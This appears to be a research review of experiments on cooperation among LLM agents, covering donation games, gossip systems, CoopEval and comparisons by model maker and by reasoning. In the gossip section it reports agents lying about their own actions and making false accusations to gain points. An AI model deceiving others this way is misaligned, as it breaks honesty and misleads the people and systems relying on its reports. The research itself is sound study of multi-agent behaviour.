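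Vallinder and Hughes discuss three explanations for Claude's success: more generous first-generation agents, better punishment of free riders, and a mutation bias towards generosity. Their data are compatible with all three. In six of the ten generations in the best Claude run, survivors had been more generous than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations in the best GPT-4o run. One might expect six out of ten by chance, and Vallinder and Hughes call the effect "quite weak". They also note that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. They suggest that future work test for a mutation bias by comparing new agents' strategies against a fixed background population.

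Two of the five societies did not become generous, which counts against the simplest form of mutation bias, in which Claude always moves towards the same generous strategy. The bias would have to depend on how generous the survivors' strategies already were, which is possible because newcomers were told to modify the advice they received rather than start afresh.

### A neutral comparison

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) separates selection from mutation bias directly, by running the same kind of population with and without selection. The task is arithmetic rather than cooperation. Twenty agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differing only in their system prompts, solve problems with five-digit numbers for 25 rounds.

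In two simulated markets, agents earn 100 units of currency per answer and go bankrupt if their balance falls below zero. One market fines them 500 units for each wrong answer. The other charges one unit for each token they generate and does not penalise mistakes. A new agent replaces each bankrupt one, using a rewritten version of a prompt from one of the five most profitable agents.

In the neutral condition, agents have no balances. Each round, the program removes two agents at random and replaces them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Prompts still vary and pass from one agent to the next, but success has no effect on which ones spread. Any consistent trend must therefore come from the rewriting.

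The design also excludes learning, because neither the agents nor the model that rewrites the prompts has access to the market's rules or the results. That model is instructed only to rewrite the prompt with variation. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
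| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where survival was random, so selection may not account for all of the rise in the market with fines. Pilgrim and colleagues do not count the 29-point rise as statistically significant after correcting for their 12 tests, but they say they cannot rule out some mutation bias towards longer and more careful answers.

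They attribute three of the four changes in the markets to selection, because the final values differed significantly from those in the neutral condition. The exception is the increase in tokens in the market with fines. When the market charged for tokens, selection worked against the apparent bias, so its effect on accuracy was probably larger than the observed 27-point fall.

Subtracting the neutral trend would be too crude, however. The neutral condition replaced two agents per round and the market with fines replaced 0.74, so a bias had many more rewritings in which to build up in the neutral condition. A closer comparison would replace the same number of agents in both conditions.

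The collapse in accuracy under token charges is also a warning that selection can spread a flaw nobody rewarded. Agents with short answers stayed solvent, but short answers were less accurate, so the population became less accurate. Prompts that had spread by the end included "You are a silent calculator". In eight of the ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

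The same method would work for the donation game. A neutral version would choose the six survivors by lottery and hide their scores from the newcomers. If Claude's giving still rose, the cause would be a mutation bias. A second version would keep the lottery but let newcomers see the scores, which would show how much learning adds. Comparing that version with the original game would show how much selection adds. One Claude run cost Vallinder and Hughes $10.21, so five runs of each new version would have cost about $100.

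### Imitating the successful or voting on a norm

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, separated some of the ways strategies spread in a game about a shared resource. Their agents influence one another during a single game, by reporting what they earned and voting on rules, rather than passing strategies on to successors.

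The agents fish in a common lake. Each chooses an effort $e$ between 0 and 1 and catches $\alpha e R$, where $R$ is the current stock and $\alpha$ is the efficiency of fishing. The remaining stock $R^+$ then grows by

$$rR^+\left(1-\frac{R^+}{K}\right),$$

where $r$ is the growth rate and $K$ is the most fish the lake can hold. Growth is fastest when the lake is half full, so agents can take too little as well as too much. They must also eat a fixed amount each round. The game ends when the stock collapses, when the first agent starves, or after 50 rounds.

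Gupta and colleagues did not tell the agents these formulas, because they wanted to see whether agents could find a sustainable rule from experience, without relying on solutions to familiar games that they might remember from training. After fishing, an agent could pay to punish another. It also read about the catches and earnings of some other agents, so it could imitate those doing well. Finally, each agent proposed a rule for the whole group in plain language, and the group voted on which to adopt.

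The researchers checked their design with rule-based simulations, in which agents copied a more successful agent's strategy directly. The LLM agents only read about others' success and decided for themselves what to change, so they could keep their old strategy even when it was failing.

The researchers then removed imitation, voting or both for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B. Societies with neither survived for 16.2 rounds on average, those with only imitation for 17.6, and those with only voting for 27.1. The reported average over all versions is 21.0, which implies about 23 rounds for societies with both, if each version counts equally. Voting therefore helped much more than imitation, and adding imitation to voting may have shortened survival.

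This was clearest in societies whose agents started with selfish beliefs, such as "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". These societies lasted 38.2 rounds with voting alone. Gupta and colleagues suggest that imitation is risky because the agents with the largest catches look successful until the fish stock collapses. This problem does not arise in the donation game, where survivors' scores come from a finished game.

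The benefit of voting also depended on the model. GPT-4o societies with only voting lasted 16.7 rounds, compared with 32.3 for the other two models. All seven models in the full study date from 2025 or earlier, and each condition had only ten runs.

Altruistic beliefs did not always help either, so a strategy worth handing on in one environment can be harmful in another. Societies of the larger models lasted longer if they began with altruistic beliefs and the stock grew slowly, but when it grew quickly, altruistic societies of smaller models sometimes caught so little that an agent starved.

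### What is known about newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the generational donation game with models from 2025 or 2026. *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse* largely reproduced the results of an older shared-resource game and extended them to newer models. For the donation game, the best available evidence comes from related experiments that change both the game and how strategies spread.

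In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four newer models write strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes. A population of 12 agents then evolved until they all had the same attitude. More successful attitudes spread by exact copying, so no mutation bias could arise. If success made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its initial share, which provides a neutral comparison without a separate experiment.

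When the three attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperative agents won more often than either other attitude in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. With one prompt for GPT-5.4 Mini, they won 70% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and a tenth of all moves were random errors, aggressive agents won 52% to 77% of the time. Chance would give them 67%, so selection had little consistent effect under those conditions.

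Zúñiga Bolívar points out that GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donation game. The newer model or the different game may explain this. The result also reflects GPT-5.4 Mini's lack of skill at aggression, because with the default prompt its aggressive strategies earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones.

The results are bleaker for larger groups. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to be either collective or selfish. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Over 2,000 generations, users played in groups of four or 64 and tended to copy others who had earned more. Occasional random changes favoured neither attitude, so without selection about half the users would have ended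 up collective.

| | Public goods game | Collective-risk game | Shared-resource game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective users, groups of 4 | 40% | 18% | 56% |
| Collective users, groups of 64 | 11% | 9% | 19% |
| Welfare, groups of 4 | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| Welfare, groups of 64 | 4% | 23% | 15% |

Welfare is 0% at the worst possible total payoff and 100% at the best. Selfish agents took over in every game with groups of 64. In the public goods game, this is partly because a player who contributes one unit gets back half of it in a group of four but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Willis and colleagues also point to competition between groups. Random groups of four sometimes consist entirely of collective agents, who then earn more than most agents elsewhere and are imitated. This almost never happens in groups of 64.

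Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, found a similar effect with five models in a collective-risk game. Six players with 40 units each must together contribute 120 over ten rounds. If they fall short, then with probability $p$ they all lose the units they kept. Suppose $p = 0.9$, and five players contribute their fair share of 20 while the sixth contributes 18. The group misses its target by 2 units, so the five fair players end up with 2 units each on average, and the sixth with 2.2.

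If that group is the whole population, selection favours the player who caused the failure. If there are many groups, that player also competes with members of successful groups, who keep 20 units each. Huynh and colleagues accordingly found that selection within a single group of six favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 that mixed at random, selection favoured a model that contributed exactly its fair share when the risk was moderate or high.

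In the generational donation game, selection works only within a single society of 12. Generous agents can survive only if their reputation brings them more than they give away, because a rise in everyone's wealth gives no agent an advantage. Failed Claude societies lasted all ten generations, as successful ones did. If the five societies had competed for the same places in the next generation, the three generous ones would probably have filled nearly all of them.

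## When does reputation keep a group of agents cooperating?

Records of past behaviour are not enough by themselves to make a group cooperate. In the generational donation game, two of the five Claude societies never became cooperative, although every donor could see what its recipient had given before. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a 2026 conference paper, Shuhui Zhu and seven colleagues work out when self-interested players can keep giving, and then test whether LLM agents do.

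### When giving can pay

This version of the donation game adds two rules. No two players meet more than once, so a recipient can't repay or punish its donor. Players also switch between donor and recipient each time they play.

Future payoffs count for less than present ones. A point that arrives one round later is worth $\gamma$ points now, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The discount factor can reflect impatience or the chance that the game continues. In the second case, a $\gamma$ of 0.8 means an 80% chance of another round.

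Zhu and colleagues look for equilibria in which no player could gain at any point by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Whether such an equilibrium can include giving depends on how long the game lasts and what each player can see.

If everyone knows that round 36 is the last, the donor in that round has no use for a good reputation and gives nothing. The donor in round 35 can work out that nothing it does will change this, so it gives nothing either. The same reasoning applies to round 34, and so on back to the first round. Even perfect public records can't prevent this, because no donor has a reason to act on them.

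Cooperation also fails in an unlimited game if only the recipient sees what the donor did. Later partners then treat the donor the same way whether it gave or not, so giving lowers the donor's payoff by $c$ and brings nothing in return. This argument assumes that a player who gets no help doesn't respond by refusing to help the next player. In a small group, a chain of such refusals could eventually reach the donor who started it, and the fear of that might keep some donors giving.

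With an unlimited horizon and public records, cooperation can last. Suppose everyone gives until somebody refuses, and after that nobody ever gives again. A donor who gives pays $c$ now, receives $b$ next round, pays $c$ again in the round after, and so on. At the moment of the first gift, all this is worth

$$-c+\gamma b-\gamma^2 c+\gamma^3 b-\dots=\frac{\gamma b-c}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

A donor who refuses gets nothing now and nothing later. Giving is therefore at least as good as refusing when $\gamma b \ge c$, or

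$$\gamma \ge \frac{c}{b}.$$

Once discounted, the $b$ received next round must be at least the $c$ the donor gives up now. With $c=1$ and $b=5$, the discount factor must therefore be at least 0.2. At 0.99, the value in the main experiments, continued giving is worth 198.5 points. At 0.5 it is worth 2 points, and at 0.1 it is worth −0.5, so a donor should refuse.

Meeting this condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Universal defection is still an equilibrium at any discount factor, because if nobody acts on reputations, a good reputation brings no benefit and giving only lowers the giver's payoff.

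Public records are often unavailable, so Zhu and colleagues also consider gossip, in which the recipient tells everyone what the donor did. They find the same threshold of $c/b$, but their proof misses a case. In the proof, donors refuse anyone with a reported refusal, and recipients report every refusal. A donor who refuses a known defector therefore gets a bad report too, as under image scoring, and by the formula above it would do better to help. The result can be rescued if only unjustified refusals count against a donor, as under simple standing, but then gossip has to include whom the donor refused.

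### A system for gossip

Zhu and colleagues call their system ALIGN, for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network. One round of the donation game has five steps:

1. The program picks an actor, who is the donor, and a witness, who is the recipient. The other agents are the audience and can't see what the actor does.
2. The actor reads the rules, its own memory and a public log of all earlier gossip. It writes a short justification and decides whether to give.
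3. The witness sees the decision and chooses one of five tones: praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism. It then writes a message of up to 150 words in that tone, which need not be true.
4. The program adds the message to the log, where every agent can read it for the rest of the game.
5. The actor and the witness each write a reflection on how to earn more, which goes into their own memory.

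The prompt tells all agents to care only about their own points, and warns the actor that the witness will publish a message. In the main experiments, it also includes game theory advice, such as checking whether deviating once would earn more points. Removing this advice hardly changed average cooperation (83% without it, 86% with it), although some models cooperated much more and others much less.

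Each group consisted of nine copies of one model and played 36 rounds, so every pair met once and each agent was the donor only four times. The table shows the share of decisions in which donors gave, averaged over five runs.

| | No gossip, $\gamma=0.99$ | Gossip, $\gamma=0.99$ | Gossip, $\gamma=0.5$ | Gossip, $\gamma=0.1$ | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Can cooperation last in theory?* | *No* | *Yes* | *Yes* | *No* | *No* |
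| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% | 90% | 27% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 1% | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 62% | 50% | 0% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0% | 73% | 65% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0% | 69% | 36% | 4% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 97% | 1% | 2% |

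Gossip raised cooperation in all eight models when the horizon was unlimited and the future mattered. The last two models in the table follow the theory closely, giving at least 80% of the time where cooperation can last and at most 2% where it can't. In one published example with a discount factor of 0.5, DeepSeek calculated the value of cooperating as about 2, which matches the formula.

GPT-4o Mini's 99% means something different, because with gossip it gave nearly every time even when giving could not benefit it. Zhu and colleagues also count Kimi K2 and Qwen3 as reasoning models, but they used the "Instruct" versions, which answer directly, and these models' results fit the theory less well. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier.

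Averages such as Qwen3's 69% combine very different runs. The variation among its five runs is about as large as that average allows, so some groups must have cooperated almost completely and others hardly at all. One would expect this split in a game with two equilibria, where the first few decisions and messages can determine which one a group reaches.

Gossip also helped in a simulated market, where six sellers chose between high- and low-quality goods and six buyers posted reviews. DeepSeek in reasoning mode produced high-quality goods 11% of the time without reviews and 99% with them. GPT-4o Mini rarely produced them either way. In an investment game, where one player entrusts money to another, who may return some of it, Kimi K2 invested nothing with or without gossip.

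### Free riders and liars

Zhu and colleagues then added an agent that always refused to give and never posted messages. As reports about it built up, the other agents helped it less and less. No pair met twice, so the others could only have learned of its record from gossip.

In a harder test, two attackers always refused to cooperate, praised each other and made false accusations against everyone else. An agent can recognise a false accusation against itself and check reports about partners it has already met. With most models, though not all, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers.

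Agents with nothing to gain also sent some false messages. One Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused to help, and one Qwen3 agent condemned a donor who had just given to it. In theory, one such false report could end all help to a generous player under a strict rule. The high cooperation rates suggest that agents were more forgiving than the strategies in the proofs, or that such errors were rare.

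Letting donors also post their own accounts of their actions did more damage. The table compares this version with the basic system. The last two columns come from a test that replaced the written gossip with a single digit.

| | Recipients' gossip | Gossip plus donors' own reports | 1 or 0, no agreed meaning | 1 or 0, agreed meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
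| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 94% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 10% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 26% | 47% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 73% | 22% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 20% | 99% |

When donors could lie about themselves, cooperation survived for five models but fell by at least 50 percentage points for the other three. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it generally survives. Llama 4 Maverick gave 15% of the time and told the truth in only 15% of its reports, so it apparently claimed to have given nearly every time it refused. Qwen3 never gave and lied in 64% of its reports. In one first-round example, it reasoned that nobody could credibly punish it because there was no history yet, but it overlooked that the recipient's message would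 stay in the log.

### Do agents need words?

In the single-digit test, the recipient could send only a 1 or a 0. In one version, the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. In the other, the prompt defined 1 as a positive signal and 0 as a warning.

Giving the signal an agreed meaning raised average cooperation from 43% to 77%, and o4-mini's from 20% to 99%. In one example without an agreed meaning, an o4-mini donor refuses because it can't count on others to reward a signal that nobody has defined. Its incentives and the digits it could send were the same in both versions, so the difference came from how it expected others to read those digits.

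The evidence that written gossip works better than labelled digits is weaker. Zhu and colleagues report that four models cooperated less with digits than with words, even when the digits had an agreed meaning. The shortfall was 13 percentage points for Llama 4 Maverick, 13 for Gemini, 17 for Kimi K2 and 33 for Qwen3. But with only five runs each, these differences are all roughly one standard error or less, and three other models did slightly better with digits. A good-or-bad label that everyone understands may therefore work about as well as written gossip.

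Written messages could still have an advantage when a donor refuses to help a known defector. The donor needs to avoid a bad reputation, and a sentence can explain the refusal more easily than a 0 can. This experiment was unlikely to detect that advantage because its groups almost always cooperated, so such refusals hardly ever occurred.

Reflection mattered even less for most models. Without it, six of the eight still gave at least 97% of the time, but Kimi K2 and Qwen3 stopped giving altogether.

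### Did the generational game have a known end?

Zhu and colleagues criticise *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* for testing agents in games with a finite horizon, where cooperation is not an equilibrium. The games last 12 rounds, but the agents don't know that, so they can't reason backward from a known last round. Their incentive to cooperate depends instead on how likely they think another round is. Gifts double in value, so $c/b$ is one half. By the simple formula, giving can be in an agent's interest if it thinks another round is at least as likely as not.

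The unlimited games in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* also stop at a fixed point that the prompt doesn't mention. They could hardly run longer, because nine agents form only 36 pairs and no pair may meet twice. The main difference is that Zhu's prompt describes the game as endless, while the generational game leaves its length unspecified. An agent in the generational game may therefore expect the game to end sooner, which makes giving less attractive but not irrational.

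Zhu and colleagues are more convincing when they object that the generational game assumes central monitoring. A program gives each donor an accurate record of past gifts, so no agent can lie about another. Companies whose agents deal with strangers may have no such record and would have to rely on other agents' reports.

### CoopEval

Accurate records did surprisingly little to sustain cooperation in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compared several ways of making cooperation worthwhile for selfish agents. In the repetition condition, the same players met every round. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* illustrates this kind of repeated interaction with a supplier who provides reliable service today to keep a valuable buyer. In the reputation conditions, agents met new partners every round and saw part of those partners' history.

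The basic record listed a partner's recent moves and payoffs. The fuller record also listed what the partner's earlier opponents had done before meeting it, and so on further back. Both covered the last three rounds, and after each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing.

The six contestants were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played four games:

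- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 if only one player defected.
- In a public goods game, three players decided whether to contribute to a shared pot.
- In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, both earned that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earned its own price plus 2, and the other earned the cheaper price minus 2. Each seller therefore wanted to undercut the other slightly.
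- In a trust game, one player chose whether to invest while the other chose whether to share the returns.

The table places average payoffs on a scale from 0, where everyone defects, to 100, where everyone cooperates.

| | No mechanism | Repetition | Reputation, basic record | Reputation, fuller record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 77 | 41 | 36 |
| Public goods | 3 | 33 | 17 | 10 |
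| Traveller's dilemma | 6 | 36 | 4 | 2 |
| Trust game | 9 | 89 | 67 | 43 |
| Average | 7 | 59 | 32 | 23 |

Reputation was less effective than repetition at sustaining cooperation in every game. The basic record was three-quarters as effective as repetition in the trust game but ineffective in the traveller's dilemma.

In theory, the fuller record should help. Tewolde and colleagues prove that with a complete version of it, cooperation can be an equilibrium in which players would carry out their threats. Their proof uses simple standing, which requires a player to know whether its partner's past refusals were justified. With the basic record, they prove only that cooperation can be a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which players might not carry out their threats.

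In practice, the fuller record did worse in all four games, most clearly in the trust game. But the evidence that it does harm is mixed. When Tewolde and colleagues varied the record's length and the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma, the fuller record sometimes did slightly better. Agents received it as a nested list of matches within matches, which may have been hard to use.

Agents also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. This is weak evidence against indirect reciprocity, because partners have no history only in the first round, before anyone has seen a defection. In later rounds, an agent may have met several defectors and become less willing to cooperate with anyone, including partners who had just cooperated. A fairer test compares cooperators with defectors in the same round. Tewolde and colleagues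 report that agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had just defected, so agents clearly responded to a bad record, even if they did little to reward a good one.

The reasons the agents gave are consistent with this. A language model classified these reasons and occasionally identified reciprocity in the repetition condition but not in the reputation condition, where 58% of the reasons mentioned uncertainty about other players.

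### Why do the two studies disagree?

Zhu and colleagues report 86% cooperation with gossip on average, while Tewolde and colleagues report a score of 32 for basic records in CoopEval. Much of this gap comes from comparing different games. Zhu's team also tested a version of the donation game in which both players decide at once whether to give, which makes it a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation with gossip averaged 65% in that version, and Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, the score equals the cooperation rate because each act of cooperation adds one point to the total. The two most similar games therefore have cooperation rates of 65% and 41%.

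Acting at the same moment may be harder because each player risks giving to someone who refuses in that very round.

The incentive to cooperate is also smaller in CoopEval than in Zhu's main game. CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2, so sustaining cooperation requires a discount factor of at least 0.5, and CoopEval used 0.8. Permanent cooperation is worth $2/(1-0.8)=10$ points, while defecting once and facing mutual defection afterwards is worth $3+0.8/(1-0.8)=7$. Cooperating is therefore worth 3 points more than defecting, compared with 198.5 more in Zhu's main game.

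However, weaker incentives probably explain only a small part of the gap. With a discount factor of 0.5, cooperation in Zhu's donation game comes out only 2 points ahead, yet the eight models still gave 66% of the time. Agents in CoopEval also cooperated less when the incentive to cooperate was stronger. With basic records, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma was 54% when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%.

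A more likely reason is the makeup of the groups. Zhu's groups contained copies of one model, so an agent whose reasoning led it to cooperate met others that reasoned the same way. CoopEval mixed six models, several of which often defected in the first round of the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, before they had any reason to distrust anyone.

Mixing cooperative and uncooperative models harms cooperation more when it relies on reputation than when it relies on repeated play. Two cooperative models that play each other repeatedly can ignore what others do. Under reputation, they keep meeting defectors, and defecting in return damages their own records. Tewolde and colleagues likewise suggest that a few uncooperative players may be enough to spoil everyone's interactions.

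Their evolutionary simulation supports the idea that unsuitable partners were part of the problem. When models that earned more became more common, the score for repetition rose from 59 to 99. They could not run the same simulation for reputation, because the simulation is calculated from separate match-ups between fixed partners, which reputation does not have.

The form of the information may matter just as much. A message in ALIGN contains a judgement, such as a warning that a donor can't be trusted. In CoopEval, agents see moves labelled A0 and A1 and the points each player received, and must judge one another from these. They can work out which move is cooperative but can't know whether others will read the record the same way. Zhu's digit test suggests that this uncertainty reduces cooperation, since a shared meaning raised average cooperation by 34 percentage points.

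Experiments that change one feature at a time could separate these explanations. Testing groups of identical agents with CoopEval's records would show how much the mix of agents matters, and testing mixed groups with ALIGN's gossip would show how much depends on shared judgements. Until then, the results support reputation as a way to sustain cooperation mainly in groups of similar agents that agree on what a good or bad report means.

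### Other ways to sustain cooperation

CoopEval also tested two mechanisms that don't rely on future interactions. With a mediator, an agent can hand its decision to a program whose rule everyone knows, such as cooperating only if both players have handed over their decisions. With a contract, players agree on payments that depend on their moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose a defector must pay the other player 2 points, which lowers the payoff for defecting against a cooperator from 3 to 1. Cooperation is then the better choice, because it earns 2 and defection earns 1 whatever the other player does.

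The average scores were 70 for mediators and 80 for contracts, compared with 59 for repetition. However, mediators and contracts both need someone to enforce them. A contract is useless if a defector can refuse to pay, and there may be no authority that could force agents from different companies to pay.

Reputation can also work by changing who deals with whom. In the donation games above, a program chooses the partners, so an agent can punish a defector only by refusing to donate to it. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (Ren, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes RepuNet, a multi-agent system (MAS) in which agents choose their connections. The agents update one another's reputations after each encounter and through gossip, then decide which connections to keep.

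Groups with RepuNet sustained cooperation. Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off those with bad ones. In one scenario, agents without RepuNet formed only sparse, loose connections. About 90% of the gossip was positive. Cutting off a defector may harm an agent's own reputation less than refusing to give.

Ren and colleagues also report statistically significant correlations between agents' reputations and their behaviour. These correlations are weak evidence that agents cooperate to protect their reputations, because the system bases reputations partly on behaviour, so some correlation would arise anyway. Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with some altruistic agents. It may therefore help existing cooperators find one another without giving selfish agents a reason to start cooperating.

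## How far does cooperation depend on the model and on how the game is described?

Whether a group of agents cooperates depends partly on which model they run on. The largest comparison so far is *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation across providers and generations* (Affonso, April 2026), which tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 different games, including auctions, bargaining games and ten games of cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The models played 51,906 games in total and made 826,990 decisions. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds.

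### The maker, the generation or the size?

In games that mainly reward skill, the models played similarly. In coordination games, where players usually gain by making matching choices, they matched between 62% and 85% of the time. They differed more in the cooperation games, where Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time and GPT-5 Nano 1.5%.

Affonso concludes that a model's maker is the best predictor of its cooperation. The table gives the cooperation rates for the three companies with the most models. The nine more expensive models played only against scripts, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Each of these models played one trial per script and game. The 16 cheaper models also played against one another, with five trials per pairing and game.

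| | More expensive models | Cheaper models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 71.5%, Sonnet 4.6: 70.9%, Opus 4.5: 70.4%, Sonnet 4.5: 69.0% | Haiku 4.5: 39.8% (39.3% with extended reasoning) |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 53.7%, GPT-5.3: 23.0%, GPT-5.4: 48.4% | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5%, GPT-4.1 Nano: 15.1%, GPT-5 Mini: 6.3%, GPT-5 Nano: 1.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro: 35.7% | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 8.3%, 2.5 Flash: 28.5% (26.5% with extended reasoning), 3 Flash: 56.8% |

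A model's maker predicts how often it cooperates less well than this conclusion suggests. Across these 20 models, the maker accounts for about 36% of the variance in cooperation rates. Whether a model is in the more expensive group accounts for about 38%, although that figure mixes the effect of model size with the effect of different opponents.

A model's cooperation rate depends partly on its opponents, because most of these models reciprocate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. For Haiku 4.5, the rates were 68.5% and 5.1%. But Opus's opponents cooperated 72% of the time and Haiku's only 50%. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's and Haiku had responded at the same rates as before, it would have cooperated in about 51% of these rounds instead of 37%, closing nearly half the gap with Opus.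 Some of the difference between the opponents results from the models' own play, since tit-for-tat cooperates more with a player that cooperates.

Google's cheaper models became more cooperative with each generation and OpenAI's became less so. Among the more expensive models, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated less than Gemini 3 Pro, and GPT-5.4 cooperated more than twice as often as GPT-5.3. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini would raise defection from about half of all choices to 94%. Affonso warns that a company making this change would get a model that defects 33 times as often, but that figure is the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to that of GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model.

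Zúñiga Bolívar also names the model's maker as the strongest correlate in the evolutionary study of May 2026, in which models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies that then compete. GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 25 strategies per attitude for each style of prompt, and each condition had 500 runs. When the attitudes started in equal numbers and the prompt used game-theory terms, the population became entirely aggressive in 14% of runs for Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 2% for each of the other three models. In this condition, Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore differed as much from Google's other model as from Claude and GPT.

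The share of aggressive outcomes hardly changed between generations for Claude (it was 4% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the study that introduced the method). For OpenAI it fell from 14% with GPT-4o to 2%, whereas Affonso found that OpenAI's cheaper models became less cooperative. Both results can be right, because Affonso recorded what models choose by default, while Zúñiga Bolívar told them which attitude to adopt and measured how well the resulting strategies competed.

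In the May study, each company's own model turned its strategies into program code, so poor programming could be mistaken for a difference in strategy. In August, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) removed this problem in *Not a Monolith* by having GPT-5.4 Mini write the code for four Chinese models. With the same equal start and 500 runs each, the population became entirely aggressive in 1% of runs for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, 2% for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, 8% for Zhipu's GLM-5.1 and 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four of the six pairwise differences were statistically significant. The average was 5%, the same as for the four Western models in May, so a model's country of origin did not predict its result on this measure.

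The ranking of the laboratories is less secure than the significance tests suggest. When the prompt used a real-world story instead of game-theory terms, DeepSeek had the lowest rate of the four, at 13%, and Kimi rose to 18%. Having a different model write the code for about a tenth of the strategies raised DeepSeek's original figure from 9% to 13%. It also raised the number of combinations of model and prompt in which cooperation was the most common outcome from six to nine, out of 12.

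The three comparisons suggest that a researcher needs to know the exact model to predict how much it will cooperate. Knowing its maker narrows the range somewhat, but its generation has no consistent effect. The apparent advantage of larger models still needs to be tested with all models facing the same opponents.

### Does reasoning make agents selfish?

Two studies from 2025 argued that reasoning makes models worse at cooperating. The models they tested are several generations old, so their figures are out of date, but later work has not settled the question.

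Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the program multiplied by 1.6 and split equally. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without. In the group with sanctions, an agent could pay one token to give another member one token or take three away.

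When all seven agents are in one group, an agent gets back $1.6/7$, or about 0.23, of each token it contributes. A selfish agent therefore gains from contributing only if each token also brings it at least 0.77 tokens in rewards or avoided punishment.

The four chat models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and people in the original experiment contributed 18.3. OpenAI's reasoning models averaged between 5.4 and 12.6. The study defines free-riding as contributing five tokens or fewer. The chat models never did this, while o1-mini did it 69% of the time.

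This is thin evidence about reasoning in general, because all the reasoning models came from one company, and o1-preview and the high-effort version of o3-mini had only one run each. o3-mini also showed the opposite pattern. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* tested how reasoning affects cooperation within a single model. In its public goods game, each of four players either kept 100 points or put them into a pot, which the program doubled and split equally among all four. A contributor got back 50 of its own 100 points. GPT-4o contributed in 96% of single-round games when it answered directly, but in only 33% when it had to write out 15 steps first. Asking it to reflect on its answer and respond again reduced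 cooperation by 57.7%.

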